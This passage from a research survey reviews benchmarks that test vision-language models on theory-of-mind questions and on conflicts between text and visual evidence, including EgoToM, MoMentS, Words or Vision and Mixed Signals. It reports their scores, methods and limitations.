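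The nearest evidence comes from text, and some of it suggests that reasoning models can have the same problem. In the ParaphrasedToMi scores, OpenAI's o1-preview got 100% of false beliefs right and only 36% of true ones. For o3-mini, more reasoning made the imbalance worse:

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65.5% | 62.5% |
| Medium | 38.5% | 90.5% |
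| High | 28.5% | 99.5% |

The average stayed between 64.0% and 64.5%. Extra reasoning doesn't always have this effect, though. OpenAI's o1 improved from 37.0% to 49.0% on true beliefs as its reasoning effort increased, and changed little on false ones.

De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four passed the ordinary first-order Sally-Anne test. In one of the altered stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in the open, so Adu should be able to see it on returning. In its reasoning summary, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. All four models failed both stories of this type. On a similar pair with transparent containers, only GPT-5 earned partial credit.

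These failures resemble GPT-4o's, but the flower story leaves the reader to work out what Adu can see, which de Haan and colleagues argue requires picturing the scene. GridToM's text describes what the yellow agent can see, so a model that fails with the flower story might well pass GridToM from the text.

Other results are more encouraging. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers report that GPT-5 put almost 100% probability on the container where a mistaken character would look, while GPT-4o was erratic. GPT-5 did much the same on an image version of the task. But the task covers only false beliefs, so it doesn't provide the comparison with true beliefs that matters here.

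*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on illustrated children's stories and counted a story as correct only if the model got every question right. On belief stories whose text was sufficient by itself, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 98.1% with or without the pictures, and GPT-5.4 scored 96.2% either way. GPT-4o rose from 92.4% to 98.1% when it received the pictures. So adding images to a complete text needn't cause the kind of drop that GPT-4o showed on GridToM. But the stories aren't matched pairs, and drawings that illustrate a story are easier to interpret than seven frames of triangles on a map.

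Li and colleagues always gave each video its own description, but researchers could also use GridToM to test how models answer when the two conflict. They could show the closed-door video with the open-door description. A model that followed the video would then answer red, and one that followed the text would answer purple. GPT-4o would be a poor choice for this test, because it answers red most of the time even when the door is open in both the video and the description.

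## EgoToM and MoMentS: real and acted footage with narration or transcripts

The benchmarks described so far use simulated videos, and the simulator's record supplies accurate text. Footage of real people has no such record, so someone has to write down what happens or software has to transcribe what people say. Two benchmarks from 2025 compare this kind of text with the footage itself. EgoToM uses first-person recordings with written narrations, and MoMentS uses short films with transcripts of the dialogue.

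### First-person video of everyday tasks

Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of GridToM, built *EgoToM* from 785 clips in Ego4D, a large collection of video from wearable cameras. The camera wearer, known as C, might be ironing a shirt or putting together a computer. Each question is about C at the moment the clip stops, between two and a half and four and a half minutes in. The 351 questions about C's goal have three options each, while the 334 about C's belief and the 354 about C's next actions have four.

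Ego4D's annotators had already narrated the clips in short, timestamped sentences. GPT-4-Turbo read the whole narration of a clip, picked a turning point, and stated C's goal, C's next three actions and the belief that led to them. In the prompt's example, C picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, so C must have believed that the thread was too thick for the needle's eye. To produce the wrong options, GPT-4-Turbo read only up to the turning point and proposed other beliefs and actions that would fit the same goal. The researchers then watched the videos and removed poor questions.

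The correct belief is therefore the one that best explains what C did next. Nobody asked C what they believed, and they might have trimmed the thread because the end was frayed. Li and colleagues accept that a person can hold several beliefs at once and that dividing the options into true and false is sometimes too rigid. The questions also don't come in matched true-belief and false-belief versions, so they can't show whether a model confuses a person's belief with the state of the scene, as GPT-4V seemed to do on MMToM-QA.

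### Last frames and last lines

Language models answered from the narration, vision-language models answered from frames, and GPT-4-Turbo did both. The narration or frames covered varying amounts of the clip before the question. Liu and colleagues later read GPT-4-Turbo's scores off the original charts, so the percentages below are approximate.

| Context | Goal, text | Goal, video | Belief, text | Belief, video | Next action, text | Next action, video |
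|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Last line or last frame | 60 | 78 | 34 | 50 | 32 | 41 |
| Last 5 seconds | 68 | 85 | 44 | 51 | 36 | 47 |
| Last 30 seconds | 82 | 87 | 48 | 53 | 45 | 44 |
| Everything so far | 85 | 83 | 47 | 45 | 44 | 42 |

With very little context, GPT-4-Turbo did much better with frames than with narration, scoring 50% on belief questions from the last frame and 34% from the last line of narration. With everything up to the question, it scored about the same with either source. Longer context raised its belief score by 13 points with text and lowered it by 5 with video.

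Much of this difference comes from how the models received the video. GPT-4-Turbo got 20 evenly spaced frames however long the context was. That is four frames a second over five seconds, but only one every 8 to 14 seconds over the whole clip so far, so a longer context gave a sparser view of the moment in question. The model received every line of the narration at any context length, with 60 to 180 lines per five minutes of video. VideoLLaMA2-72B took only eight frames, and its accuracy on belief questions fell steadily from 54% with the last frame to 46% with the full context.

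The last frame contains more information than the last line of text, but its advantage also depends on whether the model can extract that information. Two smaller open-weight models, CogVLM2 and the 7-billion-parameter VideoLLaMA2, scored 34% and 33% on beliefs from the last frame, no better than GPT-4-Turbo did from the last line.

Four people who knew nothing about the project answered 225 of the questions from video. They scored about 88% on goals, 72% on beliefs and 78% on next actions when they saw the last 30 seconds. Their scores were almost the same when they saw only the last five seconds. With the longer clip, they improved some answers but changed others from right to wrong, possibly because the earlier footage distracted them from the final moment.

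The gap between people and GPT-4-Turbo is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They removed those that GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 3.1 405B could reliably answer from the options alone, which left questions where GPT-4-Turbo's first guess tended to be wrong. That is why it scored well below chance without any context. The researchers didn't filter the questions by people's guesses in the same way. The smallest Llama model, which wasn't used to filter questions, scored 36% on beliefs with no context and 40% with the full narration, so the narration helped it little.

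### The reach for the scissors

In one question about C's next actions, the video ends as C reaches for a pair of scissors. The narration doesn't mention this, and the language models struggled with the question. The annotator probably either thought the reach was too minor to narrate or wrote a line only once C had picked up the scissors, after the cut-off.

Suppose the last frame shows scissors that the narration doesn't mention, and only one of the four options involves cutting. Someone who sees the frame can choose that option. A person with only the narration knows what C has been doing but would find all four options plausible, since GPT-4-Turbo wrote the wrong ones to fit the same goal. They couldn't work out from the text that the scissors were there.

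But the viewer hardly needs theory of mind either, because the reach is the start of the action that the correct answer describes. Li and colleagues note that the annotators' timestamps are imprecise, so the final frames sometimes show C starting the next action. They suggest that this may have helped people more than models. It could also explain part of the last frame's advantage over the last line, even on belief questions, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the belief and action options in pairs. A model that can see which action is coming therefore has a strong clue to the belief.

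Other questions depend on something that happened much earlier. In one, C has already checked a lawn mower's oil tank, so C wouldn't believe the oil is low. A narration can record the check in a single line, but video sampled at one frame every ten seconds may miss it.

### Newer models on EgoToM

Scores on beliefs have risen slowly when models receive the full video context. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B 24 frames each, and both scored 51.3% on beliefs. On next actions, Gemini scored 55.6% and Qwen3 scored 44.4%. Their method of adjusting a model's attention heads raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's belief score from 43.6% to 59.8%.

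Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reality vs Counterfactual*, used 30-second clips with 32 frames each and a test set of 150 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% on goals, 62% on beliefs and 68% on next actions. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the benchmark's other 872 questions by reinforcement learning. To make the model use the sequence of events, they based part of the reward on how often it was right with the frames in order, compared with the same frames shuffled.

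The trained model rose from 54.7% to 84.7% overall, slightly above the human figure of 83.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the comparison of ordered and shuffled frames, had already reached 82.7%, only three questions fewer. On 120 questions from another first-person benchmark, the trained model improved only from 51.7% to 57.5%, so most of what it learned seems specific to EgoToM. GPT-4-Turbo was given C's future when it wrote the correct options but not when it wrote the wrong ones, which may have left differences in content or style that a model can learn. Any such pattern can't have been very obvious, since supervised fine-tuning on the same data reached only 56.0%. Testing the trained model without any video would help show whether it relies on such a pattern.

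### Short films and their dialogue

For *MoMentS*, Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 16 annotators write 2,335 four-option questions about 168 short films with human actors. The questions cover seven abilities, and some cover more than one. The accompanying text contains what people say but not what they do.

| Ability | Questions | What one answer explains |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | 1,026 | An old man hands over a beer and leaves a cabin so that another man will follow him and talk |
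| Emotions | 599 | In a conversation, one woman is annoyed and the other is angry |
| Desires | 386 | A girl who has just read a sign wants to go inside |
| Beliefs | 379 | A woman thinks that a man watching television is aggressive |
| Knowledge | 329 | A soldier is curious about a boy's bottle because he doesn't know what is in it |
| Percepts | 316 | A woman failed to protect herself because she didn't see a man come up behind her |
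| Non-literal communication | 222 | A man asks another whether he likes his work, sarcastically |

Models received either the scene in question (42 seconds on average) or the whole film up to that point (about six and a half minutes on average). The next table shows accuracy with the scene alone. Only some of the models accept sound.

| Model | Transcript | Transcript and video | Audio | Audio and video |
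|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 62.1 | 67.7 | – | – |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 52.2 | 61.5 | – | – |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 45.6 | 52.0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.4 | 44.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 45.8 | 56.2 | 48.5 | 55.6 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 39.6 | 48.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV | 38.4 | 43.1 | 34.2 | 43.6 |

Adding video to the transcript raised every model's score by 3 to 10 points. Three people who watched the longer version of the films with sound averaged 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions.

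Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that the models still rely mainly on text, but the scores without any context make that less clear. LLaVA-Video-7B got 40.1% from the questions and options alone, so the transcript added 5.5 points and the video a further 6.4. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the transcript added about 2 points and the video 6. These small models gained little from either source, and no more from the transcript than from the video. The experiment didn't test silent video alone, so we can't tell how they would have done without the dialogue.

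Video helped less with the longer version. Its benefit fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 for LLaVA-Video-72B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did 3.3 points worse with video than without. The models received 64 frames either way, so the sampling rate dropped from about three frames every two seconds to one every six. Increasing the number of frames to 96 did not consistently improve results.

Adding the video to the transcript helped most on questions that the annotators had marked as depending on body language. It raised scores on these by 7.9 points on average, compared with 3.6 on questions that depended on how something was said. But facial expressions and posture can't be the only reason it helped, because the questions identify characters by their appearance, such as "the man in blue", which only the video shows. Someone who reads the sarcastic question about work in the transcript may recognise the sarcasm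 and still not know which man asked it.

Most of the films in languages other than English have subtitles in the picture, so their video also contains text. The video raised the six video models' average score by 8.8 points on the non-English films, against 5.6 on the English ones. The subtitles may have shown the models who was speaking and when, and may also have corrected the transcripts, which speech-recognition software produced. On 50 films that people had transcribed by hand, the software got about a fifth of the words wrong and missed or misattributed about 36% of the speaking time.

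Without video, using audio instead of a transcript raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score by less than 3 points and lowered the scores of the other two models in the table. With video, it made little difference whether the dialogue came as sound or text. Audio should be better because it preserves tone of voice and background sounds, but these models evidently lost about as much in understanding the speech as they gained from hearing it.

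Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, tested newer models on frames from MoMentS. GPT-5.2 scored 63.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 64.8%, while the older GPT-4o scored 70.7%. Prompting the models to describe what was visible before interpreting it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 6.5 points but slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. All of these scores are well below the human score. *MeetingToM*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers meetings in which people appear to agree but privately don't, and also finds that models make poor use of non-verbal cues.

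### When the text is the person's own thoughts

In the experiments above, the models had to infer beliefs that nobody had stated. In *Investigating Theory of Mind Capabilities in Multimodal Large Language Models*, van Groenestijn (2024) instead recorded 13 participants at Delft University of Technology thinking aloud as they moved objects around a simulated house. In each round they carried two objects to new places, then came back to find them. In half of the rounds the objects had moved in the meantime, and a robot dog was also wandering around and moving things.

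This produced 94 usable recordings, each with first-person video and a transcript of the participant's thoughts. Three OpenAI models had to list every change in what the participant believed about an object's location, and when it happened. For example, the participant might come to believe, 15 seconds in, that the tomato soup can is in the laundry room.

Van Groenestijn had no direct access to the participants' beliefs, so checked the lists against two things that nearly all participants had confirmed knowing: which two objects they had moved and where these ended up. The table gives the percentage of recordings in which a model got both objects right, and the percentage in which it got both final locations right.

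| Model | Objects, text | Objects, video | Objects, both | Locations, text | Locations, video | Locations, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 2.2 | 77.4 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.6 | 52.7 | 79.6 | 48.4 | 9.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 75.0 | 0.0 | 79.1 | 44.3 | 0.0 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo usually listed one change of belief or none when given only the video. They also mislabelled objects and reported some that weren't there. They received at most one frame in 50, and the recordings left out the navigation hints on the participants' screens, so the video lacked some of the reasons for what people did.

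van Groenestijn also measured how far each model's lists agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Lists from text alone and from both sources agreed at 61 on average, while lists from text alone and from video alone agreed at 2. It would be easy to conclude that the models ignored the video whenever they had text. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on final locations rose by 14 points when it had both, although it scored zero from video alone. One possible explanation is that the two sources complemented each other. Participants sometimes gave a vague location such as "the kitchen", and a model that knew from the text which object to look for could then have used the frames to see where it went. With 94 recordings, though, the rise comes to only about 13 cases.

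The large advantage of text is weak evidence about theory of mind. If a participant says that they left the sugar box on the night stand, the model only has to extract the belief from the sentence. Even then, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o mini sometimes listed a participant's desire as a belief.

### What a narrator has already decided

A narration falls between a transcript of dialogue and a record of someone's thoughts. Li and colleagues call human narrations an "inherently lossy compression" of the video. The scissors question shows one kind of loss. Another occurs when narrators use the same words for different things. For example, they can call each of several lumps "the dough", so a reader can't tell which one C thinks is ready.

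A narration also adds something, because the narrator has interpreted the scene. In the frames, a hand closes around a small metal object. "C picks a pair of scissors" identifies the object, separates one action from the next and marks it as worth mentioning. The narrator has done much of the perceptual work that a vision-language model would have to do for itself. Some verbs go further and describe the person's mind. Here are three ways to narrate the same invented footage:

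| Narration | What a reader learns about C's mind |
|---|---|
| C opens a drawer | Nothing directly |
| C checks a drawer | C wants to know what is in it |
| C looks for a screwdriver in a drawer | C wants a screwdriver and thinks it may be in the drawer |

The third version states C's goal and gives most of the answer to a question about C's belief. A language model that answers these questions correctly from the text may only be repeating the narrator's inference. EgoToM gives text a further advantage because GPT-4-Turbo produced the correct answers from the same narrations that the language models later read.

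A narrator's interpretation can also be wrong in a way that the video doesn't expose. If the narrator wrote that C opened a cupboard when C opened a drawer, the frames would contradict the text. But if the narrator wrote "C looks for a screwdriver" when C was looking for tape, no frame would contradict the text until C took the tape out. A model could compare every line with the video, find no conflict, and still get C's goal wrong. An experimenter could find out how much of a text-only score depends on the narrator's interpretations by rewriting every line to describe only visible actions, such as "C opens a drawer", and asking the same questions again.

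## Still images with false captions: which source models follow

The benchmarks described so far pair each video with text that their makers meant to be accurate. Most experiments with false text use photographs, charts and diagrams. Their questions are about visible facts, such as the colour of an object or whether a cat is on a table, and none are about what anyone believes. These experiments are relevant because the researchers created the contradictions on purpose and know which answer each source supports.

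### Corrupted text in four visual tasks

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, added text to 5,500 questions about images. The questions covered everyday photographs, documents, mathematical figures and the brands of web pages. The researchers asked each question with three kinds of text:

- Matched text supports the right answer and is enough to answer the question without the image.
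- Corrupted text is also enough to answer without the image, but it leads to a wrong answer.
- Irrelevant text is a passage from Wikipedia that has nothing to do with the image or the question.

GPT-4o wrote the matched and corrupted texts for most of the tasks, and the prompt warned models that the text might contain errors. To measure which source a model followed, Deng and colleagues took the questions on which it gave different answers when shown only the image and only the text, then showed it both together. The text preference is the share of these final answers that matched the text-only answer, leaving out any that matched neither earlier answer.

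The next table covers the questions about photographs, for eight of the ten models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy with corrupted text | Text preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
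| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost 51 points when it received corrupted text, while Claude Sonnet lost none. Models with similar text preference ratios can still differ widely in how much they lose. GPT-4o lost about 8 points and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35, although their ratios are similar. The ratio leaves out answers that agree with neither source, and Qwen2-VL-7B probably gave many of those, which suggests that corrupted text can cause errors even when a model doesn't follow it.

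The same model's text preference could also vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o's was 1% on web-page brands, 18% on documents, 27% on photographs and 49% on mathematical figures. In the brand task, the text was the page's HTML code, where a phishing site can insert a false brand name. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy on this task fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's rose slightly.

These conditions are hard for a model because each corrupted text directly answers the question the model is asked. If the text were instead a description of a kitchen with one false detail among dozens, the model would first have to work out that the detail mattered.

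### Prompts, model size, order and certainty

Telling a model to focus on the image helped only a little. Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference was 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image. With the image instruction, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 34.3%.

In the LLaVA-NeXT family, larger models followed corrupted text less often, with text preference falling from 85.5% at 7 billion parameters to 74.4% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model followed matched text about as often as corrupted text, so it hardly distinguished good information from bad. The 13-billion-parameter model followed matched text about 12 percentage points more often than corrupted text, and the 34-billion-parameter model had a similar gap.

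In *Words or Vision*, Deng and colleagues tested the effect of source order on one model, Phi-3.5. Putting the text before the image increased the model's preference for text, for all three kinds of text. This gives some support to the argument in *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) that a measurement made with only one order may partly reflect that order.

Which source a model followed also depended on its certainty, which the researchers estimated from the probability it assigned to its own answer when it had only one source. Models tended to follow the image when they were certain about it and uncertain about the text, and to follow the text in the opposite case. When they were uncertain about both, they often gave an answer that neither source supported. Some preference for text may therefore be a reasonable response to an image that the model can't read well. But certainty is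 a poor guide to truth here, since a clear but false sentence can produce a very certain answer.

Further training made a much bigger difference than instructions did. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples that included all three kinds of text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. Both models' accuracy with matched text fell by about 5 or 6 points, so they relied somewhat less on correct text.

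The researchers suggest that the underlying cause is an imbalance in training data. For a model trained on *N* text-only examples and *M* examples that combine images and text, their upper bound on expected error includes a term for interference between the two kinds of data. This term is *M*ε/(*N* + *M*) for text-only problems and *N*ε/(*N* + *M*) for combined ones, where ε measures the interference. With nine text-only examples for every combined one, the terms are 0.1ε and 0.9ε. This could help explain why a model is worse at using images, but a bound on average error doesn't determine which source the model will follow when image and text conflict.

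### A preference that changes with the task

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found that models sometimes strongly favour the image. They started with problems in which the image and text gave the same answer, then changed the text by rule or by hand. For example, a problem might pair a plot of one polynomial, with its roots marked in red, with the formula for a polynomial that has one different root.

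The score is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text, counting only problems the model solved when the image and text agreed. A positive score means the model followed the image more often than the text.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected points in a graph | +37.5 | +38.2 | −7.8 | +23.4 | +52.3 |
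| Shape of a function | −7.8 | −39.8 | −53.9 | −53.5 | −65.2 |
| Polynomial roots | −44.4 | −29.0 | −29.4 | +56.8 | +42.3 |
| Science questions | +6.0 | −44.4 | −46.4 | −42.4 | +19.1 |
| Spatial descriptions | −71.9 | −74.4 | −71.9 | −54.9 | +6.9 |

On several tasks, models relied less on the text and more on the image as the problems got harder. With polynomials of degree 1, they mostly followed the formula, but they relied more on the plot for higher degrees. When a graph had at least 32 edges, most models followed only the image.

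It made sense for GPT-4o to use the plot to find roots, because it scored 98.8% from the plots alone and 34.7% from the formulas alone. But accuracy doesn't explain all of its preferences. On the shape of a function, it strongly favoured the formula even though it did about equally well from either source (92.5% from plots and 94.1% from formulas). On spatial descriptions, it slightly favoured the image even though it did much better from the text alone.

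In other experiments, difficulty has the opposite effect. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with prompts that misstated the number of objects in an image. The models stopped correcting the false number as the true number increased. The two results are compatible if models rely less on whichever source becomes harder to use. A higher-degree polynomial has a harder formula, but its roots are still marked on the plot. Adding objects makes the image harder to count, while the false number stays just as easy to read. By the same reasoning, a crowded kitchen might make a model rely more on a false description.

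Pezeshkpour and colleagues also let models answer "mismatch". Half of the test pairs conflicted, so a model could score 50% by always giving the same verdict. GPT-4o scored 87.3% on the shape of a function but 67.6% on graphs, and Qwen2-VL-72B scored 50.1% and 52.7% on the same tasks. A model that could reliably detect conflicts would be safer than one with a fixed preference for either source.

### Asking for the image or the caption

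Another way to study conflicts is to tell the model which source to report, so that each question has a clear right answer even though the sources disagree. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired images with false captions, such as a photo of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said, and it chose from five options that included both the dog and the cat.

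They tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on five sets of images. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when they had to report the caption, because they tended to name what was in the image. LLaVA-1.5 often did the opposite on two of the image sets. Qwen2.5-VL's behaviour depended on the images:

| Image set | Asked about the image | Asked about the caption |
|---|---|---|
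| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 91.7% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet100 (objects and animals) | 88.3% | 86.6% |
| CUB-Color (colours of birds) | 59.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 34.5% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 31.4% | 98.4% |

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have made the caption easier to use than the image. Hua and colleagues found that individual attention heads partly determine whether the model follows the image or the caption.

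A model may answer "cat" when asked about the image, or "dog" when asked about the caption, because it failed to keep the two sources apart. Neither answer necessarily shows which source the model treats as true. Keeping sources apart also matters for belief questions, as with Mary's false statement to Michael about the carrot.

### Objects, attributes and relationships

*Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides contradictions into three types. In an object conflict, the text mentions something that isn't in the image. In an attribute conflict, the text and image contain the same object, but a property such as its colour differs. In a relationship conflict, they contain the same objects, but the relationship between those objects differs.

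Any of the three could change a belief judgement in a household scene. Suppose Maria watches from the hall, through the open kitchen door, as Tom moves her keys from a drawer to a bowl. She now thinks the keys are in the bowl. The third column gives false statements that would lead a reader who believed them to answer "the drawer", and the fourth gives false statements that wouldn't change the answer.

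| Conflict | Example from the paper | Changes the answer about Maria | Leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The text mentions a cat, but the image shows only a dog | A tall screen stands between Maria and Tom | A vase stands on the windowsill |
| Attribute | The text describes a red apple, but the image shows a green one | The kitchen door is closed | The bowl is blue |
| Relationship | The text puts a cat on the table, but the image shows it on the floor | Maria has her back to Tom | The kettle is to the left of the bowl |

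Conflicts about relationships are probably the most likely to affect judgments about beliefs, since an object's location and the direction a person faces are both relationships. A false statement that Tom put the keys in a coat pocket would also change the answer here, because Maria was watching, unlike in the earlier example.

Models also did worst on relationship conflicts in MMMC (Multimodal Modality Conflict), a dataset by Zhang and colleagues that puts the contradiction in the question. For example, a question might ask the colour of a ball when the image shows a surfing dog and no ball. GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 49.9% of object conflicts, 66.0% of attribute conflicts and 74.4% of relationship conflicts. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 42.3%, 54.1% and 62.8%.

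In one attribute conflict, the question was about what was behind a blue trolley, but the trolley in the image was orange. GPT-4o answered that there were cyclists behind the blue trolley, then listed an orange trolley among the other things in the scene. It had apparently detected the right colour but didn't use it to correct the question.

Across all conflict types, asking models to check the image first made almost no difference to GPT-4o's rate of such errors. It reduced the overall rate for Qwen2-VL-7B from 48.0% to 37.4% but increased it for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL from 40.6% to 60.0%.

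Whether GPT-4o favoured the text or the image also depended on the spatial relationship described in the examples used by Pezeshkpour and colleagues. It leaned towards the text for "facing" and "facing away from", and towards the image for "above" and "on top of". The direction a person faces often determines what they can see, so a false description of where Maria was facing might be particularly misleading.

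### Weighing an image against a sentence

A model could weight each source by its reliability, as in the earlier calculation about Emily's wine glass, instead of following one completely. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether six open-weight models do this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, using a method from research on human perception.

The image showed a red marker on a ruler that ran from 0 to 1. A sentence gave the marker's position, either exactly or as a range. The researchers varied how blurred the marker was and how wide the range was, then made the image and the sentence disagree by 0.05 or 0.10. The model's answers let them calculate how much weight it gave the image.

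They compared this weight with that of an ideal observer. In the simplest version, the ideal weight on the image is

$$
w = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2}
$$

where σ_v and σ_t are the model's typical errors from the image alone and from the text alone. If these are 0.05 and 0.10, the image should get a weight of 0.8. With the marker at 0.40 in the image and 0.50 in the text, the best estimate would then be 0.42.

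All six models gave the image more weight when it was relatively more reliable, but most changed the weight much less than they should have. A slope of 1 would mean that the model's weight rose in step with the ideal one, and a slope of 0 would mean that it didn't respond to reliability. Xie and Alanwar's stricter calculation, which treats every position in the stated range as equally likely, gave these slopes:

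| Model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.11 |

Even these slopes may overstate how much the models blended the two sources. Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the text. A model that copies the text on 70% of trials and reads the image on the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 on the image, though it never combines the two. When the researchers removed the ruler, which made the image much harder to read, five models almost ignored the image. Models also sometimes relied too much on the image. With a sharp image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, although the exact sentence should have determined the answer.

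A second experiment tested conflicts between an image and what the models had learned about the world. The models saw photographs of recoloured objects, such as a purple banana, and reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. When the question said "the banana" instead of "the object", the probability that they reported the colour in the picture fell by 4 to 9 percentage points.

### Does training teach models to neglect a source?

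Xie and Alanwar note that people give more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the moment, and propose that models instead favour the source that best predicted the right answers during training. In question answering, the words often predict the answer well, so a model can learn to neglect the image. The reverse can happen with robots, where the layout of a scene often predicts the task and a model can learn to neglect the instruction.

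The researchers tested the second half of this argument on robot-control models in a simulator. In one set of tasks, the same scene allowed ten different goals, and only the instruction identified the right one. When they changed the instruction, a model called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new one in 97% of episodes. In another set, each arrangement of objects had always appeared with the same task during training. There the model carried out the new instruction in at most 1% of episodes and almost always did the task that matched the arrangement.

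This fits the argument, but two other results complicate it. Another robot model, π0.5, followed the new instruction in 28% of episodes in the second set and completed neither task in 42%, so the outcome also depends on how the model was built and trained. The researchers then painted a coloured square on every training image, with a different colour for each task, so that the square predicted the task perfectly. The trained model ignored the square and still followed 92% of swapped instructions. It could already use instructions, so training put little pressure on it to learn what the square meant.

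The marker experiment also counts against the strongest version of the argument, because the vision-language models took some account of reliability. A weaker version remains plausible. If captions are nearly always accurate in training, a model gains little by learning to check them against the image. Neither experiment tested this directly.

### Recognising a false claim and still following it

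*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave models evidence, as text or as an image, that contradicted what they had learned in training. The models often favoured images over text, but their preference varied with the order of the inputs, the dataset and the model family.

Text inside an image can strongly influence a model's answer about what the image shows. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a line drawing of a cat with "DOG" written over it. Asked to name the animal they saw, six of seven models answered "Dog" in all 50 trials. Grok 4 Fast answered "Cat" 12 times when the question was in English and never when it was in Chinese. The drawing was very simple, and a realistic photograph might have produced different results. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) inserted false text into photographs of real places. When naming the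 country, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o mini 56.8%. These results are a reason to be careful in belief benchmarks with subtitles and with dialogue printed on the video, as in MuMA-ToM.

Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 all date from 2025, so these percentages don't measure what the best current models do. Comparable scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

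*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) separates failing to recognize that a claim is false from failing to act on it. Across 13 models, the models rejected the false claim in 85.3% of cases when asked about the image separately. When the same claim appeared in a task's accompanying description, they got 32.5% of the tasks wrong. The error rate was 27.6% even in cases where the model had rejected the claim, and those cases account for roughly three-quarters of all errors.

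An instruction to consider the image first reduced errors from 27.6% to 19.7% in cases where the model had rejected the claim. Where it had failed to reject the claim, errors fell only from 59.3% to 58.5%. An instruction to look at the image won't help much if the model can't tell from the image that the claim is false.

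## Videos with false text: evidence missed and evidence overruled

A model that accepts a false statement about a video may have missed the event that contradicts it, or it may have detected the event and answered from the text anyway. The first problem requires better vision or more frames, and the second requires training the model to follow the video when the text contradicts it.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on five kinds of altered video or misleading question. The February version groups these tests by topic (visual evidence, time and motion). A later workshop version groups them by whether the evidence never properly entered the model or entered and was then overruled.

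| Test | What the researchers changed | Their diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Camera motion | The view pans, tilts or zooms across a still scene | Missed |
| Cross-frame integration | Each frame becomes four copies, each showing a different quarter of the picture | Missed |
| False user claims | The user asserts something false about the video | Overruled |
| Language-only shortcuts | The steps of a recipe appear out of order, or the video is blank or unrelated | Overruled |
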